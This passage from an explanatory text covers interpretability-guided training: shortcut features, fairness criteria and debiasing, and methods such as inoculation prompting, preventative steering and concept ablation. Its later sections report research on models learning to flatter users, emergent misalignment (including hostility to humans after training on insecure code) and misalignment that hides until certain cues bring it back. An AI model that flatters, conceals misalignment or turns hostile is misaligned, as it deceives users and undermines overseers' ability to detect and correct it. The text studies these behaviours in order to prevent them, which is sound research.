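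This suggested a repair that needs little compute. The final layer of a classifier takes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers compute. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network normally, froze everything except that layer, and trained a new final layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group. They repeated this last step with ten random balanced sets and averaged the resulting layers. In the example, doubling the weight on the bird and halving the weight on the background would give +4 − 1.5 = 2.5. The table gives worst-group accuracy. In CivilComments, the task is to classify online comments as toxic or not, and the groups depend on which kinds of people a comment mentions.

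| Dataset | Ordinary | Group DRO | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 77.7% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 69.9% | 70.1% |

Retraining only the last layer matched or nearly matched group DRO on three datasets and achieved about three quarters of its gain on MultiNLI. Average accuracy fell, for example from 98.1 to 94.2 per cent on Waterbirds. The method needs group labels for only a small set of images, but the network should not have trained on these images, because retraining on the original training data worked less well.

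Retraining the final layer fails if the earlier layers have not learned the right feature. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with pictures whose top half showed a 0 or a 1 and whose bottom half showed something harder to recognise. When the top half matched the label in every training picture, the networks relied on it entirely and scored 0 per cent on the worst group. A new final layer could still recover the bottom half well if it showed a digit or an item of clothing, but not fully if it showed a car or a truck, which is much harder to recognise than a 0 or a 1. The new layer could recover the car or truck fully when the top half matched the label in only 99 per cent of the training pictures.

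*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias* had used a similar dataset. Its finding holds for the networks' answers, but a feature that doesn't affect the answers may still be present inside the network. A probe can also succeed even when the network has learned little. Lampinen and colleagues could read their easiest feature from an untrained network with at least 98 per cent accuracy. Kirichenko and colleagues ran an additional check for this in the two-part pictures and concluded that training had produced a meaningful representation of the harder half.

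### New features or a new readout

Last-layer retraining changes only how the final layer turns features into an answer. This is enough for a developer who wants a better bird classifier, but the circuits that detect the background remain, and another final layer could start using this shortcut again.

Group DRO can change every layer, so it could in principle build different circuits from ordinary training. Kirichenko and colleagues describe a follow-up study that casts doubt on how much it does. The study retrained the final layers of networks produced by several methods and found that the features from ordinary training were highly competitive with those from group DRO. If two networks perform equally well once their final layers are retrained, any earlier gap in performance probably came from their original final layers.

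The evidence for IRM and spectral decoupling is less direct. IRM's network scored 49.6 per cent, about chance, when shown colours without digits. Its answers therefore ignored colour, but its earlier layers may still have represented colour. Spectral decoupling left the colour rule in place but made the network use the digits too. It may have strengthened the circuit that reads digits, or only given that circuit more influence. The second is possible because Kirichenko and colleagues could also decode the digits from ordinary networks trained on a version of Colored MNIST.

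Removing some shortcuts seems to require changing a network's earlier layers. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, tend to recognise objects by texture. When an image had the shape of one object and the texture of another, an ordinary network went by shape 21.4 per cent of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with the texture information removed raised this to 34.0 per cent, but a network trained on such images from the start went by shape 81.4 per cent of the time. That network was less accurate on ordinary photographs, at 60.3 per cent compared with 76.0 per cent for the ordinary network.

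A developer can therefore start by retraining only the last layer, which takes little compute and helps locate the problem. If worst-group accuracy recovers, the network had already learned the right feature but gave it too little weight. If it doesn't, the network needs different training, and the obvious data to add is examples on which the shortcut fails. Where no such examples exist, patterning may help.

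## Training for fairness inside the network

Retraining a classifier's last layer can correct its answers while leaving the shortcut in the earlier layers. This correction may not be enough if the shortcut is a protected attribute, a personal characteristic such as gender or race that a decision should not depend on. A developer has to decide what makes the model's decisions fair, and whether the circuits behind them must also meet some standard of fairness.

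### Three criteria that can conflict

Let $z$ be a person's group, $y$ the right answer and $\hat{y}$ the model's decision, where $\hat{y} = 1$ means that the model selects the person. Three common criteria are:

- Equal selection rates, or demographic parity: $P(\hat{y}=1 \mid z=A) = P(\hat{y}=1 \mid z=B)$.
- Equal error rates, or equalised odds: $P(\hat{y}=1 \mid y, z=A) = P(\hat{y}=1 \mid y, z=B)$ for both values of $y$.
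- Unchanged output: $f(x) = f(x')$, where $x'$ is the input $x$ with only the protected attribute changed.

Suppose an employer has 100 applicants from group A, of whom 60 are qualified, and 100 from group B, of whom 30 are qualified. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for group A.

| Rule | Selected | Qualified but rejected | Unqualified but selected | Output unchanged if the group changes |
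|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select everyone qualified | 60%, 30% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | Yes |
| Select 45 from each group, qualified people first | 45%, 45% | 25%, 0% | 0%, 21% | No |
| Select everyone from one postcode | 50%, 10% | 33%, 83% | 25%, 7% | Yes |

Changing the group on an application form doesn't change the postcode, so the postcode rule gives the same output. The rule can still treat the groups very differently if they live in different places.

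Equal selection rates and equal error rates usually conflict. Let $t$ be the share of qualified people that a rule selects and $f$ the share of unqualified people. If both shares are the same in each group, the selection rates differ by

$$(t - f)(p_A - p_B),$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the proportions who are qualified. The difference is zero only if the groups are equally qualified or the rule ignores qualifications, as a lottery would.

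Which kind of error does more harm also depends on the application. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of hate-speech detection, where false alarms censor harmless posts and misses let abuse through.

### What would make a circuit fair

Researchers have no agreed definition of a fair circuit. A strict definition would require that the network not encode a protected attribute, so that no probe could recover it. A weaker one would let the network encode the attribute but not use it to reach a decision. A developer could also judge only the outputs, and call any circuit fair if they meet a chosen fairness criterion.

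*Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* (Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues, 2021) uses two examples to show why the information a neuron encodes may not match its effect on the output. In the first, a neuron tracks gender perfectly, but all its outgoing weights are zero, so removing it changes nothing. In the second, a later neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(M + W)$, where $M$ is 0 or 1 depending on the person's group and $W$ is unrelated to the group. The output reveals the group when $W = 0$ but is zero for everyone when $W = -2$. The neuron that supplies $W$ therefore controls whether the group affects the result, even though it contains no information about the group.

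Encoding is still a useful guide to which connections to cut. When Venkatesh and colleagues pruned trained networks, output bias fell further when they cut connections that carried more information about the attribute.

Forbidding the network to encode the attribute can also rule out an accurate model, because accurate predictions can carry information about the attribute. In the hiring example, guessing "A" for every qualified applicant and "B" for the rest would be right 65 per cent of the time.

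### Training against an adversary

Adversarial removal tries to stop a network from encoding the attribute. An encoder $h$ turns the input into activations, and a classifier $c$ uses them for the main task. A second network, the adversary $a$, tries to read the attribute from the same activations. The two sides train together:

$$\min_{a}\; \ell\big(a(h(x)), z\big), \qquad \min_{h,\,c}\; \ell\big(c(h(x)), y\big) - \lambda\, \ell\big(a(h(x)), z\big).$$

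The minus sign lowers the encoder's loss when the adversary predicts poorly. In practice, the algorithm multiplies the adversary's gradient by $-\lambda$ before passing it back to the encoder.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested the method on tweets. Their networks predicted either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. The protected attributes were the writer's race (inferred from location and wording), gender and age. After training, they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier to predict the attribute from its activations. They had balanced the data so that guessing would score 50 per cent.

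| Task and attribute | Attribute recovered, ordinary training | Attribute recovered, adversarial training | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% | 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% | 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% | 72.5% |

The adversaries' accuracy during training had not shown that the attribute could still be recovered. In the sentiment task, the adversary's accuracy had dropped to 49.0 per cent, yet a new classifier with the same design reached 56.0 per cent on the same tweets and 59.7 per cent on tweets that neither network had seen. A likely reason is that the encoder only has to defeat one adversary that is still learning, whereas the new classifier trains on fixed activations. Training against five adversaries at once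 reduced recovery to 54.8 per cent. Larger adversaries and stronger penalties helped only in some settings, and no version removed the attribute completely.

Elazar and Goldberg showed that information about race remained but did not show that the sentiment classifier used it. They also proved that completely removing this information would guarantee equal selection rates and equal error rates in their balanced data. That guarantee can't hold for an accurate model when the true answers differ between groups, as in the hiring example.

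In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) argue that a language model should have balanced associations with each group, and that suppressing or removing associations does not ensure this balance. They also point out that adversarial training often has to target one particular task.

### Swapping the attribute in the data

Counterfactual data augmentation keeps the loss function unchanged and adds a copy of each training example with a protected attribute, such as gender, changed. If the data contain "She worked as a nurse", the developer adds "He worked as a nurse". The pronoun then no longer helps to predict the occupation, so training is less likely to produce a circuit that links them.

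*Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) continued pretraining BERT and similar models on such data. For BERT-base, a bias score based on the probabilities of "he" and "she" fell from 1.27 to 0.08, and the score for "his" and "her" fell from 2.51 to 0.36. The study reports no loss of performance on later tasks.

The effects on decisions are less consistent. Arzaghi and colleagues converted records about people into text, ran them through a frozen language model (Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 or Phi-3) and trained a simple classifier on the activations. They augmented the data by swapping the recorded gender. On an employment dataset, accuracy rose by 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points and the gap in selection rates between men and women shrank by at most one point. On a smaller credit-risk dataset, accuracy fell by 7.5 to 9.8 points, and the gap in selection rates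 fell from 7.9 to 1.2 points with Llama but rose slightly with Phi.

This method most directly encourages the network to give the same output when the attribute changes. Like that criterion, it can miss proxies, because swapping the recorded group would not change the postcode rule's output.

### Circuits that carry bias

If a few components produce a bias, a developer could train those and leave the rest alone. Earlier studies reviewed in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) mostly found biased heads and neurons in a model's last layers. Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, searched for the connections behind "us versus them" bias, the tendency to continue a prompt about "we" more positively than one about "they". They estimated the importance of each connection in four language models as

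$$\text{score} = \left|\nabla_b L \cdot (a_{\text{original}} - a_{\text{altered}})\right|,$$

where $L$ is the bias measure, $b$ is the receiving component's activation, and $a$ is the sending component's activation on the original prompt or on one with the identity replaced.

The highest-scoring connections were mainly in the middle and later layers. Prama and colleagues describe the bias as concentrated in a small part of the network, but their faithfulness test gives weaker support for this. When they kept only the top 30 connections, the score for positivity towards "we" differed from the full model's score by 61 to 86 per cent.

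Interfering with the top 1 per cent of connections lowered Llama-3's bias score by 35.6 per cent, compared with 9.9 per cent for random connections. Interfering with the top connections also damaged the model's grammar, common-sense reasoning and next-word prediction, so those connections also appear to support general language ability.

The circuits also changed during fine-tuning. After training designed to reduce the bias, none of Llama-3's 300 most important connections for positivity towards "we" remained in the top 300, though 98 per cent did in GPT-2 Small. Even after fine-tuning on Shakespeare, only 2 per cent of the corresponding connections in Llama-2 remained in its top 300. A developer who locates a bias circuit once and then trains against it may therefore target the wrong connections.

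Many methods edit the finished model instead. Dasu (2025), in *Attention Pruning*, reports cutting gender bias by up to 40 per cent by switching off selected heads. *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (2026) removes only part of a head's output $x$:

$$x' = x - V^\top V x,$$

where the rows of $V$ are directions associated with the bias. The rest of the head's work can continue. These edits are quick to make, but the model doesn't get a chance to reorganise its computation around them, as it could in training.

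### Training only selected neurons

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *I CAN Debias*, chose which weights to train based on what they found inside models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their main test was BBQ, a set of questions that test whether a model relies on stereotypes. In one example, Daniel and Susan were both asked hard maths questions in an interview, and the model has to answer who is good at maths. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell.

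For each social category, they compared ten questions that the model answered with a stereotype and ten that it answered properly. They looked for attention neurons (single columns of the query, key and value matrices) whose effects were similar within each set but different between the two. The method selects the neurons with the lowest scores, but the printed formula gives those scores to neurons with the opposite pattern, so it may contain a sign error.

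Switching off the selected neurons reduced Llama-3.1's accuracy on these questions from 76.4 to 2.7 per cent, while switching off random neurons reduced it to 68.5 per cent. Zhang and colleagues then trained only the selected neurons on BBQ questions. Half of these questions included enough information to identify the right person, because otherwise the model learned to refuse too often. The table compares this method with training the neurons that have the largest weights and with training the small sets of weights that LoRA adds. "Jailbreak" means that the prompt also includes text meant to bypass the model's safeguards.

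| Weights trained | Mistral, BBQ | Mistral, BBQ with jailbreak | Llama-3.1, BBQ | Llama-3.1, BBQ with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 46.9% | 76.4% | 49.1% |
| Selected neurons | 97.2% | 93.8% | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Neurons with the largest weights | 97.9% | 84.4% | 97.9% | 87.8% |
| LoRA | 98.1% | 91.5% | 97.1% | 90.7% |

All three methods kept average scores on general tests within one point of the original. Full fine-tuning scored nearly 100 per cent on BBQ but reduced general performance to about 30 per cent. Limiting how much of the model could change therefore mattered, but the choice of neurons made little difference on ordinary BBQ questions. That choice helped more against jailbreaks, at least in Mistral.

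### SHIFT and the biographies

The training questions in *I CAN Debias* showed the model when not to rely on a stereotype. The training data in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) had no such examples. They trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender and profession predicted the label equally well. The test set contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

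Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Use sparse autoencoders to find the features that contribute to the classifier's answers.
2. Have a person inspect each feature and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the original biased data with those features still at zero.

The first three steps edit a finished model, and the fourth changes its training. The classifier can no longer use the features that carried most of the gender shortcut, so retraining does not simply bring the shortcut back.

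The circuit in Pythia-70M had 67 features. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promoted words associated with women. Removing all 55 raised accuracy on the test set from 61.9 to 88.5 per cent, and retraining raised it to 93.1 per cent. Neurons were too hard to interpret for a person to judge this way.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on two larger models. The table gives worst-group accuracy, where each group is one combination of gender and profession.

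| Classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.4% | 4.1% | 23.4% |
| Features removed | 76.0% | 43.7% | 67.9% |
| Features removed, then retrained | 89.0% | 92.4% | 90.3% |
| Trained on balanced data | 91.9% | 91.7% | 90.5% |

In the larger models, the edit alone left a serious problem, but retraining brought the classifier to about the level reached with balanced data. Simpler methods did as well on the largest model. A probe restricted to named concepts, much like a concept bottleneck, scored 91.5 per cent on its worst group.

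SHIFT needs trained sparse autoencoders and a person to inspect their features. Yin and colleagues reduced the computation by using a sparse regression to find relevant features in a single layer. With retraining, their method took 125 seconds on the 9-billion-parameter model, compared with 1,056 for SHIFT, but someone still had to inspect the features. The classifier can also use any gender information that the autoencoders don't capture.

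### Whether less biased associations give fairer decisions

Much of this work assumes that reducing bias inside a model will make its decisions fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested this assumption on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. They measured how much closer career words were to male words than to female words, then raised or lowered this bias and trained systems on the altered embeddings. Across hundreds of systems, the bias in the embeddings did not reliably correlate with the gap in performance between groups.

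Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, found a similar mismatch in eight current language models. When forced to guess a person's background, most models strongly linked elite Chilean surnames with high-status schools and universities. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave elite names 62 more points out of 100 for high status than it gave common names. The models then scored applicants who differed only in surname. In five models, including Gemini, the surname's effect on scores was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. Models with stronger associations did not show reliably larger effects on decisions (correlation 0.20), although eight models are too few for a precise estimate.

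*Bias after Prompting* (2025) criticises earlier studies for using different metrics to measure bias in the model and in the task. Using the same metrics for both, it found that bias in pretrained models can carry over to prompted tasks.

Changing the associations and then measuring decisions is a more direct test. Arzaghi and colleagues did this with questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", to which the model could answer "women" or "men". They minimised

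$$L = -\lambda_1 L_{\text{stereo}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{anti}} + \lambda_3 (p_{\text{stereo}} - p_{\text{anti}})^2 + \lambda_4 L_{\text{KL}}.$$

Here $p_{\text{stereo}}$ and $p_{\text{anti}}$ are the probabilities of the stereotypical answer and its opposite, and $L_{\text{stereo}}$ and $L_{\text{anti}}$ are the usual losses on those answers. The last term keeps the model close to its original behaviour on neutral prompts. In Llama-3.1, the stereotypical answer's share of the probability fell from 78 to 53 per cent. Without the squared term, Gemma-2 gave the opposite answer every time.

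Another objection is that fine-tuning may undo such a change. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) attributes bias in the final task mainly to the fine-tuning data, which can partly overwrite what a model learned before. Arzaghi and colleagues therefore fine-tuned their altered models to predict income, employment and credit risk, with no further correction for bias. Gaps between men and women were smaller than with unaltered models in 23 of 27 comparisons.

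This is evidence that some of the effect survives, but many of the improvements were small. Llama's gap in selection rates fell only from 30.8 to 30.3 points for income predictions, and it rose from 5.0 to 11.8 points for credit predictions. LoRA also keeps the original weights frozen, so full fine-tuning might preserve less of the change.

### Closing the gap by lowering everyone

A gap can close because the worse-off group gains or because the better-off group loses, which critics call levelling down. In one example from the credit data, the gap narrowed although both groups lost accuracy. With Phi-3's activations, data augmentation reduced the accuracy gap between men and women from 5.4 to 0.7 percentage points, while overall accuracy fell from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent. Because overall accuracy lies between the two groups' accuracies, each group must have scored at least 74.1 per cent before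 (79.5 − 5.4) and at most 71.4 per cent afterwards (70.7 + 0.7).

Fairness training can avoid levelling down. In the biographies, SHIFT with retraining raised accuracy both for the worst group and on average. The objective also matters, because a penalty on the gap between groups can reward worse results for the better-off group, while worst-group training does not.

Selection rates are harder to equalise without loss when places are limited. In the hiring example, selecting 45 people from each group means rejecting 15 qualified applicants from group A. Accuracy is not limited in this way, so making a model less accurate for one group does not by itself make it more accurate for another.

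## Using interpretability tools to guide fine-tuning

SHIFT used interpretable features to stop a classifier from relying on gender. Developers can use interpretability tools in a similar way when they fine-tune a language model to act as an assistant. They often train the model on pairs of answers, adjusting its weights to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely. The two answers usually differ in several ways, and marking one as preferred doesn't show which difference matters. If the preferred answers are more accurate but also more flattering, the model also learns to flatter.

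### How one preference teaches two lessons

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, analyse this problem using a known result about training with a reward. If training also penalises departures from the original model, the best possible outcome is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the original model's probability of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Training tilts the original probabilities towards highly rewarded answers. Developers who train on pairs don't set $r$ directly, but the preferences in their data imply one. If that reward is a sum of scores for separate concepts, each concept multiplies an answer's probability by its own factor.

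Suppose that accuracy multiplies the probability by 4 and flattery multiplies it by 3, and that the original model gives four kinds of answer equally often:

| Kind of answer | Original model | Trained on both concepts | Flattery explained away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and flattering | 25% | 60% | 40% |
| Accurate and plain | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| Inaccurate and flattering | 25% | 15% | 10% |
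| Inaccurate and plain | 25% | 5% | 10% |

Ordinary training raises the share of flattering answers from 50 to 75 per cent, which triples the odds of flattery. A developer can explain the flattery away by supplying another reason for it, so that the weights don't have to account for it. The share of flattering answers then stays at 50 per cent. Accurate answers rise to 80 per cent in both cases.

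Bhalla and colleagues describe four ways to do this:

- Data filtering removes the examples, or single tokens, in which flattery accounts for the preference, or gives them less weight.
- Inoculation prompting adds an instruction such as "Flatter the user" during training and removes it afterwards. The instruction already makes flattering answers likely, so the model has less to learn from them.
- Activation steering has the same effect from inside the network. The developer adds a direction that represents flattery to the activations during training.
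- Reward shaping subtracts a flattery score from the reward, $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda s(x,y)$. The score $s$ can come from a probe or a sparse autoencoder feature, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction.

For prompting and steering, they write the loss on one pair as

$$\ell = -\log \sigma(\beta\Delta + \lambda A).$$

Here $\Delta$ is how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer, $A$ is how far the prompt or the steering alone shifts the original model towards it, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The gradient is proportional to $1 - \sigma(\beta\Delta + \lambda A)$. Before training, $\Delta$ is zero, so this factor is 0.5 without the correction $\lambda A$. If $\lambda A = 3$, the factor is about 0.05, and the pair has about a tenth of its usual influence. Gradient starvation works in the same way, but here the developer causes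 it on purpose. One drawback is that the model also learns less about accuracy from the pair.

### Planted traits and a real dataset

To test the four methods, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to show unwanted traits. In a set of example conversations, they rewrote the answers to 5 per cent of the prompts to show a trait, such as cheerfulness, overconfidence or a habit of mentioning goblins. They also made preference pairs in which only the preferred answer showed the trait. Training on this data taught the model each trait. For example, it mentioned goblins in half of its answers to one set of test prompts.

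All four methods could reduce the traits substantially, but filtering was less reliable for diffuse ones. The researchers filtered single tokens, which works for goblins because they appear as particular words. Overconfidence can be spread through the tone of a whole answer, leaving no small set of tokens to remove.

With a real dataset, a developer doesn't know in advance what the model will learn. Bhalla and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to compare preferred and rejected answers in Dolci, an open dataset with about 260,000 usable preference pairs. They predicted which groups of features would become more common after training, and their predictions accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in the changes they observed. The comparison also showed that some of Dolci's preferred answers comply with unsafe requests, and models trained on Dolci refused fewer harmful requests.

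Reward shaping corrected this most consistently, in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Inoculation prompting did not consistently help. Steering worked poorly on the preferred answers, and the trained models became less responsive to the refusal direction. It worked better on the rejected answers, where the data were training the model not to refuse.

Reward shaping can also strengthen a trait. When the researchers used it to make a model more playful, playfulness rose with $\lambda$, but scores on tests of general ability fell roughly in proportion.

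The tilt formula treats concepts as independent, but in real data they often aren't. When the researchers corrected one kind of formatting, such as bold text, other kinds, such as emoji and tables, often became rarer too. Autoencoder features were more selective than simpler probes but reduced the formatting less. The researchers also tried to prevent four narrow habits, including flattering users who asked about physics and inventing links to resources on sensitive subjects. Only the invented links became rarer by a statistically significant amount. These results are a better guide to practice than those for the planted traits, which the researchers could define and label in advance.

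### Asking for the unwanted trait

Inoculation prompting is the easiest of these methods to use. Wichers and colleagues, who proposed it in one of two 2025 papers called *Inoculation Prompting*, point out that a developer has to change only the prompts. In the other paper, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each example. Tested without the instruction, the model answered new questions in English but often still in capitals. When the training instruction mentioned capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

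The method also reduces emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. A model trained to write insecure code might express hostility to humans in a conversation about something else. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts for three datasets: one of insecure code, one of ways to cheat on tasks, and one of only odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Emergent misalignment fell sharply in every case, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

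The wording of the instruction matters. For insecure code, an instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked, but a very similar one that didn't mention errors failed. Tan and colleagues propose that a good instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. In another test, the instruction "You are Alice" inoculated a model against answering in capitals only after they had taught it that someone called Alice answers in capitals.

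However, an inoculated model may still learn the trait and express it only in some contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that inoculation can hide misalignment that reappears when a prompt contains certain cues, and cites a small experiment in which the instructions that best prevented misalignment were also the best at bringing it back. Tan and colleagues had similarly found that the instruction "You write insecure code" could still make an inoculated model broadly misaligned, although they had never used it in training. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts that brought back more of the suppressed behaviour produced activations closer to those produced by the inoculation instruction. This suggests that the mechanism behind the trait often survives, and that a test using only neutral prompts can miss it.

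### Adding the trait to the activations

Preventative steering supplies the trait through the activations instead of the prompt. Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed it in 2025 as a use for persona vectors, which are directions that represent character traits. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, describe how to make one. A developer asks a model the same questions under an "evil" instruction and a "helpful" one, and averages its activations at one layer under each. The vector $e$ is the difference between the averages, and fine-tuning proceeds with the vector added:

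$$e = \bar{h}_{\text{evil}} - \bar{h}_{\text{helpful}}, \qquad \tilde{h} = h + \alpha e,$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the steering. The developer stops adding the vector once training ends.

It may seem odd that adding a trait can prevent a model from learning it. Suppose that either of two weights can produce the trait, both start at zero, and the training examples show the trait at strength 1. If steering contributes an amount $s$, the loss is

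$$(w_1 + w_2 + s - 1)^2.$$

Without steering, training changes the weights until they add up to 1, and the model acquires the trait. With $s = 1$, the loss is zero from the start, so neither weight changes, and the trait returns to zero when the developer removes the steering. With $s = 2$, training pushes the weights' total to −1, away from the trait.

Kaczér and colleagues compared several defences against emergent misalignment. When they fine-tuned models on example answers, preventative steering worked very well and kept the models' answers coherent. But it could stop a model from learning at all in reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own answers and training favours those with high rewards. Both preventative steering and inoculation prompting interfered with narrow tasks that called for bad answers. Inoculation prompting also prevented emergent misalignment less well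 in a 7-billion-parameter model than in a 32-billion-parameter one.

The best method overall was to mix safe examples, excluding refusals, into the training data. The researchers chose examples that misaligned models predicted much less well than an aligned model did. This method did not use the model's internals, so a developer whose only goal is to prevent emergent misalignment may not need an interpretability tool.

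Preventative steering can also affect behaviour it doesn't target. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned three models on data that taught either sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) or hallucination (making up facts). It raised the steering strength from 0 to 3 and measured how often harmful requests from a standard set succeeded.

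| Model and trait | Trait score, strongest steering | Harmful requests that succeeded, no steering | Harmful requests that succeeded, strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
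| Qwen2.5-14B, hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Fine-tuning without steering raised the trait scores to between 89 and 100 per cent, so even the strongest steering removed only part of most traits. Steering aimed at hallucination affected the models' refusals much more than hallucination itself. The change in refusals was an improvement, perhaps because the hallucination data had weakened them and steering counteracted this. But Llama became slightly more willing to comply with unsafe requests after steering aimed at sycophancy. In Qwen2.5-14B, that steering left the success rate in the table unchanged, but compliance on another set of unsafe requests rose from 42 to 59 per cent.

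Scores on a general-knowledge test varied by no more than 2.1 percentage points as the steering increased, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed these effects. Each figure comes from a single run, which makes the small differences uncertain.

### Removing a concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the unwanted concept from the activations instead of adding it. If a direction $v$ of length 1 represents the concept, each training step uses

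$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v.$$

For example, removing the direction $v = (1, 0)$ from $h = (3, 4)$ leaves $(0, 4)$. Later layers receive nothing along $v$, so they can't learn to depend on it, and the model has to fit the training data in another way. After training, the developer stops removing the direction. The retraining step in SHIFT uses the same idea.

*Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) describes a small test of whether it matters if features are suppressed during training or afterwards. The model had learned to produce the kind of content that its training data warned against. When the researcher set four related features to zero in the finished model, it still did so 88 per cent of the time. After further training with the features held at zero, the rate fell to 0 per cent, with a modest loss of programming ability. The paper's explanation is that other features could produce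 the same behaviour in the finished model, and only a change to the weights removed the association.

### Working with gradient descent

Removing a direction doesn't always work. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of a model trained on maths solutions written in pirate style. The model gets better at maths but also starts to talk like a pirate. Goodfire, which sells interpretability work, breaks each gradient into parts that correspond to autoencoder features and labels the parts in plain language, so a developer can see that the same example teaches both maths and pirate speech.

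In the example with two weights, removing the pirate part of each gradient means blocking the gradient for $w_1$. The model still acquires the trait, because the training examples still show it and training raises $w_2$ to 1 instead. Goodfire says this also happens in real networks, where the model learns another way to express the concept. Its main principle is therefore not to fight gradient descent. Steering follows this principle because it removes the need to learn the trait, which leaves no pressure to learn it another way.

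Neel Nanda, who studies interpretability at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the CAFT paper, has an argument that helps explain why CAFT can succeed even though it blocks a direction. Gradient descent generally takes the easiest route to a low loss. If undoing the intervention is the only way to fit the data, training constantly pushes the model to undo it, but if another solution fits the data, the intervention only has to be harder to undo than that solution is to learn. In the SHIFT experiment, for example, a classifier that couldn't use gender could use profession instead. Pirate text offers no such alternative, because a model can't predict pirate words without learning some pirate speech.

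Emergent misalignment lies between these cases. A model can learn to give bad financial advice without becoming hostile in general, but Kaczér and colleagues cite evidence that becoming generally misaligned takes smaller weight changes than learning the bad advice alone. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tested how long an intervention can hold in this situation. They looked for autoencoder features that differed between an ordinary and a misaligned version of Llama-3.1-8B. They kept only the features that could misalign the ordinary model when steered one way and repair the misaligned model when steered the other way.

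They then fine-tuned the ordinary model with a penalty on changes to these features:

$$L_{\text{block}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \in K^+} \text{ReLU}(z_k - z_k^{\text{base}})^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-} \text{ReLU}(z_k^{\text{base}} - z_k)^2\right].$$

Here $z_k$ is the activation of feature $k$ in the model during training, and $z_k^{\text{base}}$ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original model. $K^+$ contains the features that rise with misalignment, and $K^-$ contains those that fall. If a feature in $K^+$ has an original activation of 2, raising the activation to 5 adds a penalty of 9, while lowering it to 1 adds none. The penalty leaves the model free to change in every other respect.

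A strong penalty reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 93 per cent across six kinds of training data. The share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the intended task fell by 4.1 per cent. But the misalignment could return when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained the model for much longer, even with the penalty. Their tests suggested that the model had come to rely on other features or layers. This fits Nanda's argument, because the penalty made general misalignment harder to learn but didn't remove the reason to learn it.

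Goodfire wants to give developers much finer control over training, an approach it calls intentional design. A language model would use a written set of principles to select what another model should learn from each example. Goodfire cites patterning, gradient routing, preventative steering and CAFT as influences. It acknowledges that its current methods mostly handle simple behaviours.

### Rewards from a probe

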